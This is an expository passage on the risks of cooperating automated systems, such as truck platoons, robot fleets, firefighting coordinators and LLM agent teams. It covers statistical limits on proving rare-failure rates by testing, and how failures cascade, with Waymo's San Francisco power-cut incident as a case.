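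*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such a gap when testing 67 language models on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. With so few problems, the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent.

The problem may be smaller for the platoon than these results suggest. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, whereas five truck makers might train their sign readers on separate recordings. But those recordings would all show the same standard signs, and snow on a sign would obscure it for every truck, so the sign readers could still make the same mistakes.

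### Learning with one partner and meeting another

Units that learn together can come to depend on conventions that nobody wrote down. Suppose one maker trains its warehouse robots together and they learn to move left when they meet, while a rival's robots learn to move right. Each fleet completes a million simulated encounters among its own robots without a collision. When robots from the two fleets meet head-on, both move to the same side of the aisle and collide. The simulations gave no information about this case because they never mixed the fleets.

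This problem may become more common. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train AI agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Training with many partners should help, because a habit that suits only one partner will often fail with the others. But makers would need access to one another's robots or to good imitations of them.

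When partners keep learning, each changes the situations the others face. Suppose robots from two fleets give way half the time at a crossing in the first week. Each fleet learns from that week's data that the other often gives way, and trains its robots to keep going. In the second week, neither gives way and they collide. Each fleet's estimate of how often the other gives way was accurate for the first week, and more data from that week would not have corrected it for the second.

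Putting a system into use makes others adapt, so the conditions it was built for no longer hold. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity. In the paper's invented example, competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure restaurant tables, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system has met its own objective.

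Mutual adaptation can also make a group more predictable, for example if the robots settle on always giving way to the right. Trivedi and colleagues point out that several stable outcomes are usually possible, and that details such as timing and interface design may determine which one a group reaches. An engineer may therefore be able to list the likely outcomes but not predict which will occur.

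### Coordinators for firefighting aircraft

In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) tested how well learned coordination carries over to a new setting. They simulated a firefighting fleet of five seaplanes and five small electric aircraft that take off vertically. Every ten minutes, a central coordinator gave each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas, and the aircraft then chose its own targets. The coordinator learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) over 150,000 simulated fires.

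The researchers trained one coordinator on a model of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California and another on an invented fire in the Pyrenees. They then tested both coordinators, a fixed rule and random tactics on the same 1,000 new fires in each place.

| Coordinator | Palisades fires contained | Pyrenees fires contained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
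| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The Palisades coordinator performed excellently in the Palisades but did no better than random tactics in the Pyrenees, where the fires were much harder to contain. The aircraft and available tactics were the same in both places. The Pyrenees coordinator kept most of its advantage when moved to the Palisades. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the easier fires put little pressure on a coordinator to learn good tactics, since even random ones usually worked.

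Training on both places at once largely solved the problem. With the same total number of training fires, this coordinator did as well as each specialist in the place where that specialist had trained. It also had the best average score on a Greek island where no coordinator had trained. On a scale where 1 means no damage, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.59 for the fixed rule and 0.38 for the Palisades specialist. Training on one place after the other worked less well, possibly because training on the second partly erased what the coordinator had learned from the first.

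When the researchers made the Palisades weather hotter, drier and windier, the combined coordinator's score still fell from 0.97 to 0.38. It scored higher than the alternatives, so the tests were much better at predicting which coordinator would score highest than what its score would be.

The simulation assumed perfect information and aircraft that always followed their assigned tactics. It also used one central coordinator, which left out the problem of unfamiliar partners. A real fleet from several agencies would probably be harder to predict.

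### Teams of language-model agents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises work by Cemri and colleagues on seven popular frameworks for building teams of software agents. About 42 per cent of failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles, and about 37 per cent from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. *ToMAS* (2026) cites 1,642 annotated runs in which most failures likewise came from specification and coordination rather than weaknesses in the underlying models. Testing each agent alone would miss many of these failures.

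*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses 3,211 failed runs and attributes them more to failures of repair, checking and agreement than to initial errors. The most likely kind of failure changed with the task and the size of the team, so tests of a three-agent team may not reliably predict how a seven-agent team will fail. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often teams fail.

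Agents also have trouble pooling what they know. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents that each saw part of a problem invented facts and failed to ask each other for missing ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test with groups of four. The facts all four agents had favoured the wrong choice, and facts that only one agent had pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

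Copies of the same model often act alike, which can turn a minor fault into a failure of the whole group. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. A single agent making frequent requests might have caused little trouble. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

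Like the trucks, agents from different organisations have no common authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, provides a framework for such cases.

### When cooperation lowers risk

Cooperation can also make a group safer, because one unit can make up for another's failure. Kabir and Papadopoulos describe a factory cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do all three jobs, but only one at a time. If the first robot's drill breaks, that robot can swap jobs with the third. Nobody has to list the possible arrangements in advance if software can check during operation whether a workable one remains.

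Swapping jobs can greatly reduce stoppages. Suppose each of the three robots has three tools, and each tool is independently broken 1 per cent of the time. With fixed jobs, the cell stops whenever one of the three tools in use is broken, which is about 3 per cent of the time. With swapping, it stops only when no arrangement works, about 0.0006 per cent of the time, usually because all of one robot's tools are broken or the same tool is broken on all three robots. But if a faulty batch puts all three drills out of action together 0.1 per cent of the time, the cell will be stopped at least 0.1 per cent of the time, however well the robots swap jobs.

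The platoon has less redundancy than five independent cameras would provide. At close range, the third truck's camera mostly sees the back of the second truck, so the third truck cannot use it to check a report of a stationary vehicle ahead. All five cameras can see a roadside sign, but snow hides it from all of them. A digital map of speed limits would probably add more protection than a sixth camera, because snow does not affect the map.

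The benefit also depends on how the trucks combine their reports. If they all brake whenever any one of them reports an obstacle, they will miss fewer obstacles but respond to every truck's false alarms. If each truck gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the platoon will brake unnecessarily about once in 2,000 hours. Requiring a majority of trucks to report an obstacle before braking would reduce the false alarms, but the platoon would miss any obstacle that most of the trucks missed.

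Agent teams have done well when their members did not depend on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software vulnerabilities and share their findings on a forum. The team found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But it used about four times as much computation and was free to search more of the code. Within the same core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team also missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found.

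Engineers can measure joint failures directly instead of assuming that failures are independent. The five makers could run their sign readers on the same 100,000 labelled pictures and count how many all five got wrong. As Chen points out, no method of choosing among the answers can succeed when every answer is wrong, so any voting scheme would get at least that many pictures wrong. But the makers would have to share results with rivals, and a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about ten joint failures.

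## What testing can show about the probability of failure

Premise 5 is that direct tests are too short to reveal rare failures. Instead of analysing the networks, the types of scene and the interactions, the platoon's engineers could test complete platoons on the road and count the failures. If the test lasted long enough, the count would include failures from every cause, even causes nobody had thought of.

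### The upper limit after a clean test

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, where a trial might be an hour of driving or one crossing of a warehouse aisle. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers find the value of p that would make such a clean run a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

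The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. If p were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would be even less likely, so engineers take 3/n as the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the limit is one failure per 1,000 hours.

Testing can easily show that a system meets a modest target. If a warehouse robot is allowed to fail to give way once in 10,000 crossings, its makers need 30,000 crossings without a failure. Ten robots that each make 100 crossings an hour would complete them in 30 hours, so Premise 5 is false for that robot. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed for the highest failure rate that each safety integrity level permits.

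| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted rate per hour | Clean hours needed | One platoon driving nonstop | 1,000 platoons driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Test time is counted in platoon-hours. When five trucks drive together for an hour, engineers get five hours of evidence about brake valves but only one hour about how the trucks react to one another. If one failure occurs in n platoon-hours, the test is still useful, but the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to be 58 per cent longer to show the same limit as a test with no failures.

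The limit also depends on four assumptions. The first is that the system stays the same throughout testing. If a maker updates the software halfway through, the hours of testing before the update are evidence about a different version.

The trials must also represent the conditions of use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

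Engineers can easily overestimate how many of their trials are independent. Suppose the robots' 30,000 crossings involve only 300 different situations, and a robot always does the same thing in the same situation. The engineers then have only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the probability of failure is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If observers miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

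### Ten billion hours

Aviation authorities commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. Their example allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Testers with one unit would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years. To establish the rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to run those 10,000 units for about 340 years without a failure.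 Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

Faster testing helps if the system is usually idle. Suppose a system receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second. Testers can then test a day's operation in a tenth of a second, and the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so its testers have no idle time to skip.

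Computing is far cheaper now than in 1993. A data centre that ran 100,000 copies of a program at ten times normal speed would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But the copies would need 10 billion hours of realistic input, including other drivers who react to the program, so testing is now limited partly by a lack of representative situations.

Engineers have also tried to extrapolate from the faults they find. To build a reliability growth model, they test a program until it fails, fix the fault, continue testing and plot how the failure rate falls. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent with one fault removed to 0.08 per cent with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once engineers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

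Frequent faults show up first in testing. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate, so each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can only rule that out by running the program for a long time again.

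### What robotaxi mileage can establish

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would have to drive to support different claims at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim about the fleet | For deaths | For reported injuries |
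|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20 per cent of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figure in the last row assumes a one-in-five chance that the test misses the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

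Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the first of those distances. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. A count of 183 is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent, if the crashes are independent. The record is therefore very strong evidence about ordinary injuries on city streets.

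It is also good evidence about serious injuries. Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Because three is a small count, the true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

Deaths are too rare to be used alone as a measure of safety. At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would give only just 95 per cent confidence that a system's death rate is no higher than theirs. Waymo does not list deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

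Testing may not need billions of miles if the improvement is large. The 11 billion miles in the table are for detecting a 20 per cent improvement. If Waymo's cars really cause 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that they cause fewer. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach that distance within a few years.

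An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general direction of Waymo's figures. It reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. They could study only Waymo because no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

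The results also differ between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 per cent, in San Francisco. Both can be right because they count different kinds of crash over different periods. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute's study covered about 50 million miles up to 2024 and that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers only in Austin. Waymo's later data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, so the earlier result may reflect the low mileage, the type of crash or an older version of the software.

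Waymo's own crash rates are more useful than the percentage reductions for predicting its safety in a new city. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's rate has been fairly stable across five cities, so a similar rate is likely in a sixth city with similar conditions. But Waymo notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so the record contains almost no evidence about a winter in Minneapolis, or about the platoon's half-covered sign.

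The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas before the pause in November 2026. According to Sataua, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". The 82 per cent figure neither supports nor contradicts that claim, because a count of crashes on city streets doesn't include a car that drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything.

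New software versions are the hardest to assess from crash records. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would make the results less certain. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive roughly 13 million miles on the new version to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change from crash counts. The same chance of detecting a doubling in serious-injury crashes would require about 800 million miles, by which time the version would probably be long out of date. Waymo approves releases using a separate set of tests and an assurance argument, and treats the crash record as a later check on them.

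This record does not refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, because Waymo collected most of the evidence while carrying passengers. The platoon's makers could also learn a great deal from its first 100 million miles in service, but premise 5 is about what they can know before then.

### Adding earlier beliefs

Engineers usually have evidence besides the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini as saying, in a discussion among safety engineers, that the RAND conclusion is right when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Engineers can include other evidence by using Bayesian statistics. They express their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

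For example, the platoon's engineers might think it equally likely that the platoon is good, with one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or bad, with one per 10,000 hours. If they drive it for 10,000 hours without a failure, the probability that it is good rises from 50 to 73 per cent, because a good platoon would almost certainly pass this test but a bad one would pass only 37 per cent of the time.

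Now suppose that a bad platoon would fail once per million hours. It would pass the same test 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as a good one, so a pass would raise the probability that the platoon is good only from 50 to 50.2 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with a continuous range of possible failure rates. An observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. With one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must believe before the test that this chance is 46 per cent. In their model of an observer who starts with almost no opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

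A strong prior therefore needs its own evidence, which can come from the record of earlier projects that used the same development method. If ten earlier systems all met their targets, the simplest Bayesian estimate of the probability that the next will do so is 11 in 12. That leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the new system misses its target, possibly by a wide margin. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

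Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method that reduces the need to invent a complete prior. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and then calculate with the most pessimistic prior that agrees with those beliefs. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident, from their design work, that the platoon's dangerous failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it is at most 10⁻⁷. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at 10⁻⁸ and the remaining 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁷, where an unacceptable platoon is most likely to pass the test. After t clean hours, the odds that the platoon is acceptable are

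odds = 9 × e^(9 × 10⁻⁸ × t)

Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8.3 million hours of testing without a failure. Without the prior belief based on design evidence, it would take 30 million hours. The design evidence therefore reduces the testing needed by almost three-quarters, but one platoon running continuously would still need about 950 years to complete it.

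Testing helps here only because the engineers had grounds to believe that the platoon was probably much better than required. If they had said only that they were 90 per cent confident of a rate of at most 10⁻⁷, no amount of failure-free driving would raise that confidence in the most pessimistic case. In that case, all the acceptable platoons would be exactly at the limit and all the unacceptable ones just above it, so the test could not distinguish them.

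### Simulating rare events

Simulation allows engineers to concentrate on rare cases. In importance sampling, they make a rare condition common and then correct for having done so. Suppose thick snow covers one speed-limit sign in 100,000. The engineers simulate 50,000 encounters with snow-covered signs and find that the platoon brakes dangerously in 1,000 of them, or 2 per cent. The contribution of these signs to the failure probability is

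0.02 × 0.00001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per sign

With the natural mix of signs, the engineers would have to simulate about five million encounters, on average, to see one of these failures.

Another method, splitting, is useful when a failure develops in stages. Suppose the gap between two trucks falls below 10 metres in one simulated journey in 100. Engineers save the simulation's state at that point and restart it many times with different random events. If one restart in 100 leads to a gap below 5 metres, one in 100 of those to a gap below 2 metres, and one in 100 of those to a collision, the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁸ per journey. With 10,000 runs at each stage, or 40,000 in total, the estimate would typically be within about 20 per cent of the true value for the simulated platoon. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.5 billion journeys for the same precision.

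Splitting is less useful if the failure happens suddenly. The sign reader can change its label from 80 to 30 between one picture and the next, with no intermediate stage in the trucks' movements. Engineers could instead use the network's internal scores as stages, for example by looking for scenes in which the score for 30 is rising. This works only if the scores start to change before the error.

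Both methods estimate the failure probability of the simulated platoon. If snow covers ten times as many signs as the engineers assumed, the importance sampling estimate will be ten times too low. If the simulated fourth truck brakes sooner than the real one, splitting will give a very precise estimate of the wrong probability. More simulation runs would not reveal either mistake.

Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare using road data. But human drivers' crashes do not include the kinds that only software would cause.

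### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model may answer billions of requests after passing a test of a few thousand, so the makers of software agents also need to estimate the probability of failures they have not seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a way to extrapolate from a small test. The researchers estimate the probability that each request will produce a particular harmful behaviour. This probability may be tiny for every request in the test, but it varies greatly between requests, and the researchers study how the highest values grow as they add more requests.

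Suppose the highest probability of the harmful behaviour is one in 100 million among 100 requests, and one in a million among 1,000 requests. If the highest probability keeps growing a hundredfold whenever the number of requests grows tenfold, it will reach 1 per cent among 100,000 requests. The real method fits a curve to the highest values, using the same statistics of extremes that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

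When the researchers compared their forecasts with larger tests, they could predict the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used for the forecast. This is a substantial improvement on the 3/n limit, which would require testing the full number of requests. But it is still far short of the 10,000-fold extrapolation needed to go from 10,000 hours of platoon driving to 100 million. The trend might also change beyond the range that anyone has checked.

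*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling for estimating how often a language model would produce a particular unlikely word. Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the models were small, and the inputs came from a mathematically defined distribution, which makers do not have for real users. These forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble those in the test, and people who deliberately look for a harmful response will send different ones.

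### Whether AI is a special case

Someone could object that none of this is specific to AI. The 3/n limit is the same for any system, whether it is a neural network or a conventional program. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about conventional software, which airliners have used safely for decades. If engineers accept flight-control software without a measured failure probability, it seems unfair to demand one for a learned component.

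Aviation certifiers accepted long ago that testing could not measure software failure rates as low as those they require. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidelines stating that methods for estimating such rates "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Pai explains that current aviation guidelines still apply numerical targets only to hardware and rely on a rigorous process for software. He expects regulators to require both for learned components, which would be a stricter standard than conventional software has to meet.

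Engineers can also compare conventional software with a written specification, review the code line by line and sometimes prove that it is correct, but this evidence does not produce a reliable failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993, they did not think proof could give almost complete assurance for any practical problem. Researchers have since proved the correctness of a compiler and the core of an operating system, so the case for proof is stronger now, although the formal description may still differ from reality.

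Specifications and reviews give engineers good reasons to expect few faults in conventional software, and the safety record of airliners suggests that those reasons are sound. For a learned component, engineers have no line-by-line requirements to review and can prove useful properties only for fairly small networks or limited sets of inputs. They therefore depend more on testing, which is weakest for rare failures. If engineers could build a component conventionally or with learning, as with a braking controller, they lose evidence from specifications and reviews by choosing the learned version.

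The argument is less convincing for the sign reader, where the difficulty comes mostly from the task. A conventional program for reading signs would also lack a complete specification, and reviewers could check every line of its code and still not know how often it would misread a snowy sign.

Learned components have an advantage in testing when the required error rate is moderate. Pai's aircraft sign detector, for example, could miss one picture in ten and still meet its safety target. Engineers can run a network on tens of thousands of labelled pictures in minutes, which is much easier than waiting for rare failures on a runway.

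Littlewood and Strigini recommend a similar approach for software in general: designing the wider system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that allow no claim of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Testers could confirm that figure with 30,000 demands without a failure. In the platoon, each truck could have a simple radar-based brake as well as its learned camera system. If each failed independently in one emergency in 10,000, both would fail in one emergency in 100 million.

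It is difficult to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. Likewise, to confirm by testing alone that the radar and the camera fail together in no more than one emergency in 100 million, the platoon's engineers would need 300 million emergencies without a joint failure.

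## Why consequences are hard to estimate

Johnson also claims that consequences are hard to estimate. When a truck in the platoon fails to detect an obstacle, the harm depends mostly on what is around the truck at the time.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, an approach taken from the study of natural disasters. There is risk only when all three are present. The hazard is the source of potential harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure covers the people, buildings and other assets that the eruption could reach. Vulnerability is how easily it would harm them, which depends on factors such as shelters and evacuation plans.

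A mild hazard can still create a large risk. A video recommendation system does little harm to any one user, but it may reach everyone on a popular platform. A companion robot in a care home reaches few people, but they may be easy to deceive or upset.

Suppose a crate falls off the platoon's second truck and the third truck's camera component fails to detect it. On an empty road, the third truck hits the crate, damages its bumper and stops on the hard shoulder. In dense traffic, the same impact could push the truck into a lane full of cars, so the exposure is greater. If the fourth truck is carrying petrol and runs into the third, the vulnerability is greater too, because a collision that would only dent an ordinary trailer could start a fire.

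Dense traffic also leaves vehicles fewer ways to avoid a collision. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates ten vehicles that approach a crash at 108 km/h while losing some of their radio messages. The next lane is full, so they can only brake.

Some invented figures show what this does to an estimate of the average cost.

| Situation | Share of misses | Cost of one miss | Contribution to the average |
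|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 90% | €5,000 | €4,500 |
| Dense traffic | 9.9% | €500,000 | €49,500 |
| Dense traffic and a load of fuel | 0.1% | €20 million | €20,000 |

The average cost of a miss is €74,000, and more than a quarter of that comes from the one miss in a thousand that involves fuel. An engineer with records of 1,000 misses would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no fuel case, and would then estimate the average at about €54,000. If fuel cases made up 0.3 per cent of misses instead of 0.1 per cent, the average would be about €114,000. An average cost, like a small probability, can therefore be hard to estimate because it depends on events that the records may not contain.

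None of this is peculiar to AI, since a human driver could miss the same crate. Old crash records are still useful because a truck does the same damage at a given speed whether a person or software is steering it. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a paper from the US transport department and NASA, identifies the probability of failure as the main difficulty and treats severity as something designers can reduce. This seems right for a single vehicle in an ordinary collision, but is less convincing for cooperative systems, in which one failure can cause others.

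### Failures that spread between units

Delays add up when each driver reacts only to the vehicle directly ahead, as *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains. If four following drivers each take a second to react, the last one starts braking four seconds after the leader and, at 80 km/h, travels 89 metres in that time. The first follower may avoid a collision while vehicles further back do not. A radio message that reaches every truck at once removes most of this delay, but it can also spread a false alarm to all of them.

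Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2021), in *Risk of Cascading Failures in Time-Delayed Vehicle Platooning*, calculate how a collision between two vehicles changes the risk for another pair in the same platoon. Small random disturbances make the gaps vary, and the gaps are correlated because the vehicles respond to one another. If two gaps vary equally and one of them shrinks to zero, then

expected size of the other gap = d × (1 − r)

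where d is the intended gap and r is the correlation. For example, suppose the intended gap is 10 metres, its standard deviation is 2 metres and the correlation is 0.5. Normally, the chance that a given gap is zero or less at any moment is about one in 3.5 million. Once another pair has collided, the expected gap falls to 5 metres and the chance rises to about one in 500.

A negative correlation would instead widen the other gap. In this model, the correlation depends on the communication delay and on which vehicles communicate, but not on the size of the disturbances. Designers can therefore influence how far a failure spreads. However, the model assumes identical vehicles and treats a collision as a gap of zero, so it leaves out wreckage, swerving and fire.

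Errors also spread between software agents. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, five recorded steps typically separated the origin of an error from its first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. If the platoon's dispatching agent wrongly records that a bridge is open, other agents may book drivers and promise delivery times before anybody notices. The harm depends on how much they do in the meantime.

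*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines the measurements to predict how errors will spread through the team. The prediction depends on where the error enters, how the agents are connected and which agent's output counts as the final answer. Engineers can use this method when they control all the agents. When the agents belong to several organisations, Reid and colleagues warn, there can be failures that no single organisation can stop with its own controls. A firm that switches off its own agent still can't undo what its partners' agents have already done with a false message.

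### One stoppage of a hundred vehicles

A shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once. Suppose two robotaxi fleets each have 100 cars. In the first, cars stop one at a time, 100 times a year. In the second, one fault a year stops all 100 cars at once. Both fleets have 100 vehicle stoppages a year, so a table of failure rates would show no difference between them.

Now suppose each city has five recovery crews, and a crew takes half an hour to clear a car. In the first city, each car blocks the road for half an hour, which adds up to 50 hours of blockage a year. In the second, the crews clear five cars in the first half-hour, five more in the next, and so on for ten hours. The total is

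5 × 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 525 hours

or more than ten times as much. Traffic can also drive around one stopped car, but 100 stopped cars may block the alternative routes as well. The average number of stoppages is a good guide to harm only if each stoppage does the same harm regardless of how many others happen at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

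Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

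After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the effects on the city. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, because Waymo's filing shows that only about half as many cars were there.

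Waymo says in its first account that recalling the cars kept them from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery effort. The obstructions that SFCTA lists may have happened earlier, so the two accounts may not conflict. However, anyone who read only Waymo's account would have thought the consequences were milder.

On a normal day, a car that pauses at a dark signal gets a prompt answer and delays a few drivers. An engineer with records of thousands of such pauses could reasonably have concluded that they do almost no harm. On 20 December the hazard was the same, a stationary car, but hundreds of cars were exposed to the same conditions, and the city was more vulnerable because its streets were jammed and its emergency services were busy. The power cut caused all of this, so cars were most likely to stop when stopping would do the most harm.

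The delay also explains why there was so little warning in the early hours. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. At nine requests a minute, cars usually get an answer quickly. If requests rise by a third, to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two every minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help waits 12 minutes, long enough to block a junction.

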